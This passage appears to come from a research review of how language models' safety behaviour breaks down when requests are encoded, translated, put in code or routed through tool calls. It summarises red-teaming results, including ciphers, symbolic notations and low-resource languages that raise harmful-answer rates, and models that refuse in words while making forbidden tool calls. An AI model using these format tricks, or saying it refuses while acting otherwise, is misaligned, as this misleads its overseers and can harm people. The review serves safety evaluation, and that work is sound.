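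The paper's main purpose was to test a defence called SafeInfer, and the results suggest that a model doesn't need special training on code to become safer in code. SafeInfer works while a model is writing its answer. It first shifts the model's internal state using examples of harmful questions with safe answers. It then makes the model less likely to choose words favoured by a second model, which the researchers deliberately trained to be harmful. Although they built both steps from plain questions, the defence cut Llama-2-7b's harmful answers from 86.9% to 16.6% with the instruction-centric prompt and from 43.0% to 6.1% with direct questions, which narrowed the gap from 44 points to about 10. Nearly all of the improvement in code came from the second step, because the first had no benefit in code on its own. The defence did much less for Mistral-V2, which still gave harmful answers to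 46.3% of the questions with the instruction-centric prompt.

No one seems to have published TechHazardQA results for newer models. Banerjee's thesis, which passed its examination in December 2025, reports results for the same four models, and Banerjee and Mukherjee's summary adds no new ones. Developers have since changed how they train models to handle harmful requests, so the old rates are weak evidence about current systems. A new test would also have to account for the fact that the dataset is public and its questions may be in newer models' training data.

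## Experiments that change the form of the request

Banerjee and colleagues left each question as a sentence and changed the kind of answer they asked for. Two studies from August and September 2026 rewrote the request itself, and their results seem to conflict. Li and colleagues (*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry*) rewrote requests by a mechanical rule, and one model's rate of harmful answers rose from 13% to 74%. Zhou and colleagues reworded requests in ordinary language and found no version that was worse for every model. The two studies used very different forms, which probably explains most of the disagreement. Neither used program code, so they are only indirect evidence about coded requests.

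### Measuring skill and harm together

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's safe behaviour carries over to an unfamiliar form of text as well as its ordinary skills do. To test this, they needed to rewrite text without losing information. Converting a recipe's oven temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit does this, since anyone can convert them back. Their rules are also reversible and apply in the same way to every text, but the result looks unlike any natural language. They kept the rules simple so that a model that had learned them would not have to solve a puzzle each time.

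If T is the rule, a request x becomes T(x), and the model's response to it is f(T(x)). Li and colleagues measured task performance, U, on three standard tests: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). They measured alignment failure, A, as the share of AdvBench requests that got a harmful answer. Measuring both on original and rewritten inputs gives four quantities:

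U_o = average of U(Π(f(x))) over the test questions

U_t = average of U(Π(f(T(x)))) over the same questions

A_o = average of A(Π(f(x))) over the harmful requests

A_t = average of A(Π(f(T(x)))) over the same requests

Π stands for canonicalisation, which means converting all responses to one common form before scoring. Here that means applying the rule backwards, so that the judges read English in both conditions. Otherwise a judge that couldn't read the rewritten text might mark a harmful answer as harmless. Li and colleagues left any English in a response unchanged, because applying the rule backwards to a refusal in plain English would have turned it into gibberish. This step is easy when the rule has an exact inverse, but a program has no single English equivalent, so a benchmark for code would need another method.

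The format gap is A_t − A_o, and the change in ordinary skill is U_t − U_o. A point of arithmetic accuracy is not equivalent to a point of harm, so readers can compare only the direction and rough size of the two changes. Li and colleagues call the pattern "alignment–utility asymmetry" when the rewriting mostly preserves task performance but sharply increases harmful answers.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini shows why both measures are necessary. Before it had learned the rule, it gave no harmful answers to rewritten requests because it couldn't follow them. It scored 0% on all three tests in rewritten form, compared with between 79% and 91% on the originals. Counting only harmful answers would have made the model look perfectly safe.

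Li and colleagues therefore taught each model the rule. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini and several open models by training them further on examples. For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, they used in-context learning, which puts examples in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. The table gives averages over three runs, with 100 harmful requests and 100 questions from each test. A single figure for task performance is the mean of the three tests.

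| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, rewritten | Task performance on rewritten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, before adaptation | 0% | 0% | 0% (85% on originals) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.3% | 74.3% | 77% (78% on originals) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3% | 43.0% | Within 8 points of the originals on every test |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 12.0% | High on two tests, clearly lower on MMLU |
| Llama3-8B | 3.7% | 67.7% | 58% (52% on originals) |
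| Gemma-7B | 18.7% | 69.7% | 49% (57% on originals) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.7% | 67.0% | 38% (68% on originals) |
| Mistral-7B | 80.3% | 78.0% | 51% (53% on originals) |

Two rows don't fit the pattern well. Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly all its ability to solve arithmetic problems in the new form, so its skills did not carry over intact. Mistral-7B already gave harmful answers to most plain requests, so its rate could not rise much, as with Mixtral on TechHazardQA. Larger open models had the same problem as the small ones. Llama3-70B's rate of harmful answers rose from 2% to 63%, while its scores on the three tests changed by no more than three points.

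### How much of the gap came from the adaptation

Teaching a model a new form also changes how it behaves in the old one. After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mini gave harmful answers to 13.3% of plain requests, up from zero, and its MMLU score on plain questions fell from 79.3% to 62.7%. Li and colleagues allow for this by comparing the fine-tuned model's behavior on plain inputs with its behavior on inputs in the new form. The difference between the two excludes the general damage from fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how an unaltered model would behave in a form it had already learned.

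A more serious objection is that the training data behind the table included some harmful examples in the rewritten form, and a model may simply reproduce what it has seen. Li and colleagues trained Llama3-8B again without those examples, and it still gave harmful answers to 40.3% of rewritten requests, compared with 1.7% of plain ones. Including the harmful examples widened a gap that was already there without them.

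Removing harmful examples from the prompt had mixed effects on the commercial models. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of harmful answers to rewritten requests fell from 43% in the table to 11%, so most of the original rate depended on those examples. Its rate for plain requests was 1%. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate for rewritten requests rose from 12% to 28%. Harmful examples in the prompt may have made Claude more likely to refuse, though Li and colleagues did not test this. The runs without harmful examples are a better guide than the table to what happens when a model learns a form from harmless material. In those runs, the gap between rewritten and plain requests was 10 points for Gemini, 28 for Claude and 39 for Llama3-8B, which was smaller than in the table for Gemini and Llama3-8B but larger for Claude.

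Another experiment tested whether training on more refusals would close the gap. Adding refusals in plain English to Llama3-8B's training barely helped, leaving the harmful rate on rewritten requests at 38.3%. Adding the same refusals in rewritten form cut it to 8.3%, with almost no effect on task performance, as mismatched generalisation predicts. However, this result comes from one small model, and SafeInfer, which Banerjee and colleagues built from plain questions, made Llama-2-7b much safer in pseudocode. The results might differ because Llama 2 had learned code during its main training, whereas Llama3-8B had only just learned the rewritten form.

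Li and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful plain requests from harmless ones using the internal state of Llama3-8B. In the model's middle layers, the probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 99% of the time. On rewritten requests this fell to about 80%, so the state still reflected the harm, but less distinctly. The team then replaced part of the model's internal state during a rewritten request with the state recorded from the plain version. In the model trained without harmful examples, this cut harmful answers from 52% to 2%. The model evidently still had a working refusal mechanism, which the rewritten requests triggered only weakly.

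### Whether the comparison was fair

An arithmetic problem differs from a harmful request in many ways besides harmfulness, so test scores could stay stable even if the model handles open-ended requests differently. To address this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 benign counterparts to the AdvBench requests, such as a request for an article on protecting endangered species, with the same subject, structure and approximate length. People then checked whether each answer fulfilled the request. Across four models, rewriting the requests lowered success on the benign ones by only 0.7 to 4.4 points, while harmful answers rose by 51 to 64 points. This is stronger evidence than the exam scores because the benign requests closely resemble the harmful ones.

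The format of the answers is a weaker part of the design because, in the main experiments, models wrote out ordinary tasks in plain English before answering them but did not do this for harmful requests. Li and colleagues also tested the same answer format for both kinds of request, using versions of Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B trained without harmful examples. The format gaps were 39 and 30 points, respectively, when neither kind of request had the plain-English step, and shrank to 12 and 3 points when both had it.

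Li and colleagues prefer not to have the model restate harmful requests in plain English before answering, because the restatement triggers its ordinary refusals. That makes sense for testing whether refusals carry over to the new form. The smaller gaps measured with restatement also matter for predicting harm in practice, since a model that reasons in English before it answers may restate the request without being told to.

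With only 100 harmful requests, sampling error alone is about 9 points either side of GPT-4.1 mini's 74.3%, and Claude's 12% is compatible with a rate from about 7% to 20%. The spreads Li and colleagues report with their averages are narrower because they cover only variation between runs. The team also extended the test to 300 requests for three models, and the gaps barely changed, but the extra 200 were rewordings of the first 100, so they add little independent evidence. Sampling error of this size cannot explain a gap of 61 points, but it does make the differences between models less certain.

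Two language models rated the harm of each answer on a five-point scale, and an answer counted as harmful only if both gave it at least 3. When a person checked GPT-4.1 mini's responses to rewritten requests, the person's labels matched the models' labels in 93% to 96% of cases.

The effect varied across tests and models. It appeared on both HarmBench and AdvBench, but in a test that spread each request over three turns of conversation, Llama3-8B trained without harmful examples rose only from 12.7% to 15.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant gave harmful answers to 1% of rewritten requests and refused 70% in plain English, as if it were declining the form itself. Li and colleagues left out two newer Claude models that returned empty answers. This is reasonable because an empty answer can't show whether a model would recognise harm in the new form, but the commercial results in the table therefore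 come only from systems that accepted the form.

Rewriting also affected responses to requests that were not harmful. When the questions were rewritten, Gemini 3 Flash sided with the user's stated opinion over the reference answer in 68.7% of cases, up from 52.0%. It also chose a stereotyped answer to questions with too little evidence 15.7% of the time, up from 2.0%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that trained behaviour in general carries over to rewritten requests less well than skill does. However, the model may also have read the rewritten questions less precisely and so failed to notice when evidence was missing.

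### Harm without good test scores

If harmful answers depend on the model understanding the input, they should become less common as its understanding declines. Li and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the rewritten inputs for Llama3-8B. When the errors deleted or replaced characters, task performance and the share of harmful answers fell together, and only 0.7% of answers were harmful at the highest error level.

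With extra characters inserted at a noise level of 30%, by contrast, the model scored 1% or less on every test but still gave harmful answers to 45.0% of the requests. At 40%, it scored almost nothing, and 36.0% of its answers were harmful.

A manual check at the 30% level ruled out the possibility that the judges had mistaken gibberish for harm. It found that 44% of the responses to harmful requests and 40% of the responses to their benign counterparts were at least partly relevant, so the model could still understand the gist. A model that can make out only the word "pancakes" can supply a recipe, but it can't work out how many eggs seven people need if the seven is illegible. Exam questions are therefore too strict a comprehension check for open-ended requests, and harmless requests of the same kind as the harmful ones work better.

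### Telling a refusal from a misunderstanding

Researchers can also judge comprehension from the responses to the harmful requests themselves. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, tested five small open models on 300 harmful requests, each in a standard version and six variants with altered characters, added symbols or encoded text. Each response received one of four labels: harmful compliance, safe response, comprehension failure or indeterminate.

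In the standard version, 22.9% of responses were harmful. In the three versions that were hardest to read, at most 2.4% were, but comprehension failures rose from almost nothing to between 34% and 66%. The versions came from the same requests, so Maddula could track the 343 requests that drew harmful responses in the standard version. In each of the three hard versions, at least 235 of these requests led to comprehension failures and at most 67 led to safe responses. In one case, Mistral 7B wrote that it had decoded a harmful request and then gave a recipe for tomato sauce, which a judge that checked only for harm would have scored as safe.

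Mistral 7B produced 85% of the harmful responses, so the overall rates mostly reflect one model. Maddula included no harmless requests. The automated judge labelled responses as comprehension failures more often than a human annotator did, so the comprehension failure rates may be too high. A one-line refusal doesn't show whether the model understood the request, which makes the two kinds of safe outcome hard to separate.

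In *Same Outcome, Different Evidence*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar measure on six commercial and open models, without fine-tuning. Their "operative understanding rate" is the share of responses in which the model identifies the request and treats it as the task to respond to. Translating the request or commenting on its language does not count. They gave each model 105 harmful requests in plain English and in several other forms. GPT-4o gave harmful help with 2.9% of the requests when they were written in a cipher, and with the same percentage when they were written in a constructed language with a very small vocabulary. It understood 96.2% of the requests in the cipher but only 15.2% in the constructed language, so the low score is good evidence of safety for the cipher and almost none for the constructed language.

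The researchers also translated the compressed requests from the constructed language into English, in three increasingly explicit versions. All six models understood the most explicit version better than the least explicit one, by 15 to 41 points, but harmful answers did not consistently rise or fall across the models. Better understanding does not necessarily lead to more harm, since a model that understands more may also refuse more.

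### Rewording requests in ordinary language

Zhou and colleagues avoided most of these comprehension problems by using only English, Chinese and mixtures of the two, which their models could read without adaptation. They compared each new version with the standard wording using McNemar's test, which is based only on the requests whose labels differed between the two versions.

When Zhou and colleagues translated the requests into Chinese, GPT-4o-mini's responses went from safe to unsafe on 24 requests and from unsafe to safe on 2. If translation made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 1 in 100,000. This test suits matched pairs because a request that is unusually dangerous in every version can't distort the result.

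With 20 comparisons, a few will look significant by chance, so Zhou and colleagues applied a stricter threshold. Six comparisons passed it, and unsafe answers increased in only one of them, the Chinese translation for GPT-4o-mini, where they rose from 7.6% to 13.5%. The other 14 could have missed real effects of wording, because typically only 26 labels changed in a comparison, and the test could reliably detect an effect only if about 78% or more of those changes went in the same direction.

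Some of the apparent safety improvements may also come from changes in meaning. The judge rated 92% to 94% of the paraphrased, translated and mixed-language requests as preserving the original intent, compared with 82.4% of the indirect questions. An indirect question can turn a request for help into an abstract enquiry, and a harmless answer to an abstract enquiry isn't evidence of better safeguards.

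### Adding up failures across versions

A model's average failure rate can stay the same across wordings even when it fails on different requests. Suppose a model is given ten requests and fails on requests 1 and 2 in one wording, and on requests 3 and 4 in another. Its failure rate is 20% for each wording, but it fails on 40% of the requests in at least one wording. Zhou and colleagues call the 40% figure the union.

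Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the requests in the standard wording and to fewer in each of the other versions, but it gave an unsafe answer to 27.8% of the requests in at least one version. Across the five models, this combined rate ranged from 12.4% to 27.8%. It was 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points higher than the rate for each model's worst single version.

A union of failures across attempts can never be smaller than its largest part, and any randomness makes it grow with each extra attempt. Zhou and colleagues therefore used their five repeats of the standard wording to measure how many new failures appear by chance. This noise floor was 0 of 370 for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, which puts the true rate below about 1%. DeepSeek-V3 produced no new failures even though 98% of its repeats differed in wording. Rewording the requests exposed new failures on 9.2% of them for GPT-4o-mini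 and 6.2% for DeepSeek-V3, more than random variation can explain.

That floor applies to two models at temperature 0, so other experiments should not use it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts in 20 configurations with different random seeds and temperatures. For 32% of the prompts, the safety decision changed at least once even though the prompt stayed the same. The labels distinguished refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, so some of those changes were smaller than a move from safe to unsafe. Even so, a study that uses ordinary temperature settings could mistake a lot of random variation for an effect of form unless it measures its own floor.

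The union changed little when Zhou and colleagues kept only the versions that preserved the intent, falling from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, a single version revealed 53% of the requests in a model's union, and three versions revealed 85%. These percentages apply only to this set of five. Three of the four new versions came from the same translation system, so they probably share some quirks. A version in a very different form could add failures that none of the five revealed.

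Zhou and colleagues also compared harmful requests with harmless ones from XSTest, but the two sets did not match in topic. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) has a better design for that comparison, with 115 sets that each contain a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, along with four paraphrases of the ambiguous one. Across 20 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4, small changes in wording often changed whether answers to the ambiguous requests were safe. The instability that Zhou and colleagues found therefore also affects newer models, though it is easiest to find with ambiguous requests.

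### Why the results differ

The results conflict partly because an average is being compared with a union. The 61-point gap for GPT-4.1 mini is a difference between two averages, so it should be compared with the other study's 5.9-point increase for GPT-4o-mini rather than with the 5% to 13% of requests that failed in at least one new wording. That still leaves a large difference to explain, and the studies differ in the kind of form, the adaptation, the models and the judge.

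Judges differ enough to make rates from separate studies hard to compare. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions, and the harmful rate for the same DeepSeek V3 responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. But in each of the two studies, the same judges scored every form of the request. A strict judge would raise the rates for both plain and rewritten requests. It could produce a 61-point gap only if it made far more errors on one form than on the other, which the human checks in both studies make unlikely.

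Jiang and colleagues used the same requests and models in every form, so their results help address the other differences. Each of the six models gave harmful help with less than 3% of the requests in plain English, but with 6.7% to 56.2% of them in a symbolic notation, depending on the model. Large gaps can therefore appear without fine-tuning, although harmful examples in the adaptation clearly widened some of the gaps that Li and colleagues found.

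The choice of models is also unlikely to be the main reason. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to between 4.3% and 7.0% of requests in every version that Zhou and colleagues tried. In the symbolic notation, it understood 94.3% of requests and gave harmful help with 52.4%. The two studies used different requests and scoring, but that is a very large difference for one model.

The kind of form is the most likely remaining explanation, though whether a form is natural or artificial does not seem to be the important difference. Jiang and colleagues also translated their requests into Zulu and Yoruba, and the rate of harmful answers ranged from 3.8% to 52.4%, well above the rates in English. Developers probably do much more safety training in English and Chinese than in Zulu or Yoruba. If so, models are most vulnerable to requests in forms they can understand but have had little safety training in, as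 mismatched generalisation predicts. The cipher is a partial exception, because the models that responded to it mostly understood it but gave harmful help with no more than 6.7% of requests. Developers may have trained their models against ciphers after earlier research on them, but nobody outside the companies can check.

Program code could fall on either side, because how much safety training models get in code is not public. None of these studies tested code itself, and the symbolic notation came closest. Models already know common programming languages well, so an experiment with requests written in code would not need the adaptation that complicates the results of Li and colleagues. Their models also answered harmful requests in the rewritten form, so the gap they found can't be split into harm from reading an unfamiliar form and harm from writing in one.

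## Experiments that change the form of the answer or turn it into an action

Three studies from 2026 compared different kinds of output from the same models. Gringras, in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared multiple-choice answers with free text. Cartagena and Teixeira compared written refusals with tool calls, as did Gupta and colleagues. In all three studies, a model could look safe in one kind of output and unsafe in the other. Each study also changed something besides the form of the output, so they are better evidence that such differences exist than of how large they are.

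### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

Gringras ran 60,112 scored evaluations on six models as available in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Most of that work concerns scaffolds, programs that wrap a model in extra steps. Gringras compared answer formats in a separate experiment, in which five of the models gave 4,400 responses to 220 questions, with and without a list of options.

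The format changed most scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points. When users stated an opinion before asking a question, models avoided siding with them in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open-ended ones. Open-ended answers also scored higher on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions (85.0% against 79.3%), and on BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes (99.2% against 94.3%). On the general-knowledge test MMLU, multiple-choice answers scored 9.2 points higher. None of the questions asked for anything harmful, so the experiment is evidence about safety scores in general, but not about how often models comply with harmful requests.

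Gringras attributes the gaps to measurement, because the two formats had different scorers. In multiple choice, a program found the letter of the chosen option and checked it against a key. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open-ended answers using separate instructions for each test. If a user who loves waffles asks whether pancakes or waffles make the better breakfast, a model given two options has to pick one, and picking waffles counts as siding with the user. In free text it can praise both, and the judge has to decide whether that also counts. The score could change even if the model were no more or less inclined to agree with people.

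The models may also have behaved differently, since a model could be more likely to give an answer that flatters the user when that answer is listed as an option. When the options were removed, Opus gained 32.9 points on the opinion questions and GPT-5.2 gained 2.9. The same judge scored both, so leniency that applied equally to every model can't explain the difference. GPT-5.2 did best in multiple choice, while Opus did best in free text. The paper's abstract attributes the gap to measurement rather than to underlying safety, but the design supports only the weaker claim that the two procedures disagree.

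The checks on the judge are inconclusive. A language model reviewed 30 of the open-ended BBQ answers and found none that the judge had wrongly passed. GPT-5.2 rescored 200 answers and agreed with about 90% of the labels, but those answers came from the main experiment. On ten factual questions scored by the same open-ended judge, the gap was only one point, but with so few questions the true gap could be anywhere from 16 points in one direction to 15 in the other.

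### When a pipeline removes the options

In the main experiment, one scaffold, map-reduce, changed the form of the test as a side effect. It has the model split a question into parts, answer each part in a separate call, and combine the answers in a final call. Measured safety was 7.3 points lower with map-reduce than with direct questions, or 5.6 points lower without Opus, which Gringras had used to help build the test software. The other two scaffolds each lowered it by less than a point.

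The separate calls rarely received the answer options. Gringras recorded 150 runs of this scaffold and found option markers in 75 of the original questions, but in no more than 5 of the inputs to the separate call at any position. Only the final call received the options again.

Gringras then put the options back into every call, using 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered 40% to 91% of the lost points in four models, but none in Llama 4. The new version also added an instruction to consider the options, so the options alone may not explain the recovery.

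Removing the options raised BBQ scores in the format experiment but lowered them in the map-reduce scaffold, where DeepSeek V3.2 chose a stereotyped answer to 28.9% of ambiguous questions, up from 2.7% with direct questions. This is probably because the model still had to choose an option at the end, using notes from calls that hadn't seen the options.

Two programming errors in a side experiment also produced false findings. One left the options out of the prompt, so models never chose "unknown" and looked strongly biased. The other caused the pronoun "I" in long answers to be read as the letter of an option. This second error contributed to a 48-point gap between two software frameworks, and the gap shrank to 15 points after a correction. Gringras found both errors by reading the raw prompts and answers. A program that converts prose requests into code could introduce similar errors, and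 the averages alone might not reveal them.

### Refusing in words while making the call

The GAP benchmark, which Cartagena and Teixeira published in February 2026, tests for disagreement within a single run. They gave simulated tools in six regulated fields, such as finance and law, to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The tools returned invented records with planted personal details. After removing duplicates and errors, they had 17,420 runs, 3,887 of which used legitimate requests as controls.

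With T = 1 for a final reply that refuses and reveals none of those details, and C = 1 for a run without forbidden calls, the divergence measure is:

GAP = T × (1 − C)

In a harmless version of a run that counts toward the GAP rate, an assistant would order eggs and then write "I can't order groceries." A model that never refuses would have a GAP rate of zero, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a model is safe.

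Every request ran under three system prompts, which are standing instructions from the developer. One was neutral, and one encouraged the model to use its tools. The third, a safety-reinforced prompt, instructed the model to check that each action was authorised and to explain why it couldn't comply if a request seemed to break privacy rules. With this third prompt, models still both refused and made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of those with harmful requests. All six models did this at least once. Of the 219 runs, 167 involved a single forbidden call, and 108 came from legal scenarios.

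The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call varied much more. With the safety-reinforced prompt, it ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek. With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79.3%.

These models may not have contradicted themselves. Cartagena and Teixeira score the final reply, which comes after the tool calls, so a model might fetch a record, identify it as private and refuse to pass it on. They acknowledge this but argue that the call itself is the violation, since a real database would already have received the query. That is a good reason to count these runs as failures, but a refusal after the call is weaker evidence that words and actions come from separate decisions.

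The models are also hard to compare. With the neutral prompt, Claude attempted no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the others, but it used no tools in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools. This may be unfair to Claude, because their adjustment excludes runs with no calls, and making no call is often the right response to a harmful request.

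Harmless requests can show whether a model skips a tool call because the request is harmful or because it rarely uses tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* gave seven open models a tool for fetching web pages and paired the same web address with either a harmful request or a harmless request for a summary. The models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of the harmless requests, so they were willing to use the tool. They fetched it for 8% to 90% of the harmful requests, and in 33.6% of those calls the model also wrote a refusal.

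The same study also scored the answers models gave without using the tool. Mistral-7B fetched a page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers to another 59.5% without fetching anything. Counting only tool calls would have ranked Mistral-7B the safest of the seven models.

### Chat refusals that don't carry over to tools

GAP does not include a version of its requests without tools, although Gupta and colleagues say it does. Their own benchmark has 2,304 prompts in groups of three: a chat request without tools, an ordinary request with tools, and a request with tools that adds pressure or jailbreak-style framing. Half of the groups are harmful, so each of five open models is tested on 384 harmful groups.

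Their measure starts from the harmful requests that a model refused in chat:

divergence = chat refusals with an unsafe call in the tool version / all chat refusals

The table gives the results for ordinary tool requests, where divergence ranged from 10% to 52%. The highest figure in the study, 66%, comes from Qwen3-14B with the added pressure. The table's last column does not appear in the paper but follows from its figures.

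| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call if the model refused in chat | Unsafe call if it did not refuse in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Chat refusals carried over to tool calls only partially. Every model was less likely to make an unsafe call for requests it had refused in chat, though the difference was only about 4 points for Command R and 25 for Llama. The third column would contain only zeros if refusals carried over perfectly, and would match the last column if they had nothing to do with tool calls.

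The measure also counts only changes from a refusal in chat to an unsafe tool call. Command R made unsafe calls on 25 of the requests it had refused in chat. It made no unsafe call on about 110 of the requests it had not refused, but these don't affect its score. These cases don't show that Command R is safer with tools, because its written answers might still have been harmful. It also called a tool for only 40% of the harmless requests, so reluctance to use tools may explain some of its apparent safety.

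The wording of the requests changed along with the tools. The chat prompts don't mention tools, while the tool versions ask for particular ones. Zhou and colleagues found that rewording alone can turn a safe answer into an unsafe one, so some of the divergence might have appeared without any tools. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the tools.

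### The refusal signal inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They recorded each model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it answered chat requests. The difference between the average states for harmful and harmless requests gave a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. The refusal signal is how far a state lies along that direction.

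For harmful requests, the signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and the fifth, Llama, showed no clear change. In all five, when a run with an unsafe call was compared with a run without one, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

To test whether the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, the team raised the signal to its level for the matching chat request. This stopped 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, though Gemma had made few. The models mostly made no call instead of a safer one. Strengthening the signal enough to stop nearly all unsafe calls also stopped most harmless ones or made the output incoherent.

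Explaining most unsafe calls in those four models therefore requires another cause or a better measure of refusal. Removing a true refusal signal should make a model refuse less often in chat, but removing the measured one made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often. This is a particular problem for Qwen, which had the largest divergence. Li and colleagues found a much larger effect when they replaced part of Llama3-8B's internal state. Gupta and colleagues restored the state along only one direction, which may have been too little.

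*Before Retrieval Begins* also found a partial link between written refusals and tool calls. Changing the signal for written refusals affected the rate of tool calls in four models, but the size and direction of the effect varied. The two behaviors seem to share some mechanisms, but not in a way that would let a developer control one by adjusting the other.

### What each design held constant

The three main studies controlled for different things, and each used different scoring methods for the two outputs it compared.

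| Study | Held constant | Changed or compared | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras, format experiment | Question and model | Answers with and without a list of options | An answer key for multiple choice, a language model for free text |
| Cartagena and Teixeira | Request, tools and run | The final reply and the tool calls from one run | Word patterns for refusals, fixed rules for calls |
| Gupta and colleagues | Topic, intent and system prompt | Chat and tool versions, with different wording | A language model for chat refusals, fixed rules for calls |

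Differences in scoring matter most for the format experiment, where they could account for much of the gap. They matter less for GAP, because a run that contains both a refusal and a forbidden call is a failure however often each occurs in other runs. Scoring errors can still change the count of these runs, which was 219. When GPT-5.2 checked some of the refusal labels, 135 of its 140 disagreements were over refusals that the word patterns had missed, so the true count may be higher.

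Mismatched generalisation predicts that models trained mainly on written refusals will be less reliable when they use tools. The two tool benchmarks fit this prediction, but they don't support the strong claim in GAP's title that text safety does not transfer to tool calls. In all five models tested by Gupta and colleagues, chat refusals were associated with fewer unsafe calls. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, models also fetched pages much less often for harmful purposes. The intended use of the page changed the call rate by 19 points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the level of detail.

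Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that text and tool calls come from partly separate decision processes, and argue that safety instructions affect text more readily than tool calls. They cite unchanged tool-call rates as evidence, but those rates come from comparing runs with and without software that blocked forbidden calls. The safety-reinforced prompt reduced forbidden calls in all six models.

Those reductions are also consistent with competing objectives, since the prompt explicitly allowed the model to decline and the model was not retrained. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with the safety-reinforced prompt, up from 31% with the neutral one. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, safety reminders cut divergence from 25% to 3% in Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen. Some failures may therefore have occurred because the models had no clear way to decline. However, the prompts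 also reminded models about safety, which could have made them better at recognising harm.

Pressure to complete the task seems to affect some models. Encouraging tool use led to more forbidden calls in five of the six models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested. DeepSeek was the exception, mainly because it made fewer calls of every kind. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, encouragement increased divergence in only two of the five models, and so did adversarial framing. All five showed some divergence without either.

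A tool call differs from prose in form, but it is also an action, and a model may respond differently to a request to act than to a request to explain. A harmful tool call is therefore only weak evidence about whether the same model would give a harmful answer in pseudocode.

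## Whether scores mean the same thing across forms

A judge that makes more mistakes on one form than on the other can create a false format gap by itself, and the size of that gap can be calculated.

### How a judge can create a gap

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of unsafe responses that it labels unsafe, and its specificity, c, is the share of safe responses that it labels safe. If the true rate of unsafe responses is p, the judge correctly flags a share sp of all responses and wrongly flags a share (1 − c)(1 − p):

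observed rate = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of requests in both forms, and the judge catches 90% of the unsafe answers in both. But the judge correctly labels 95% of the safe prose answers and only 70% of the safe programs, perhaps because alarming function names mislead it.

Prose: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.22

Code: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.42

The benchmark would show a 20-point gap even for a model that behaves identically in both forms. Adding more requests would make the measurement more precise but would not correct the error.

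Judge error can also hide a real gap. If the true rate in code were 40%, but the judge flagged only 45% of the unsafe programs and labelled 95% of the safe ones correctly, the observed rate would be 21%, one point below the rate for prose.

A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its scores are comparable across systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are both unsafe half the time and the judge is right about 80% of responses from each, yet the expected scores are 46% and 60%. The scores differ because the judge misses more unsafe responses from the first system and wrongly flags more safe responses from the second. They also cite a published case in which two judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made that mistake with other models.

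Researchers who know s and c for each form can reverse the calculation:

p = (observed rate − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, this gives 20% for both prose and code. But it requires human labels in each form, because using the values of s and c measured on prose for both would not remove the false gap.

A judge's false alarms matter more when an attack gets repeated attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, it would count an attack with 50 independent attempts per request as successful on 39.5% of requests, even if every response were safe.

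### Whether judges' errors depend on form

The most direct evidence comes from a study of Chinese-language queries. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven automatic judges on four models' answers to 538 plain queries and 8,877 transformed ones. The 21 transformations included asking for answers in code-like fields and in encoded text. For the reference labels, three strong language models judged each response, a fourth reviewed disagreements, and three experts checked samples without seeing one another's labels.

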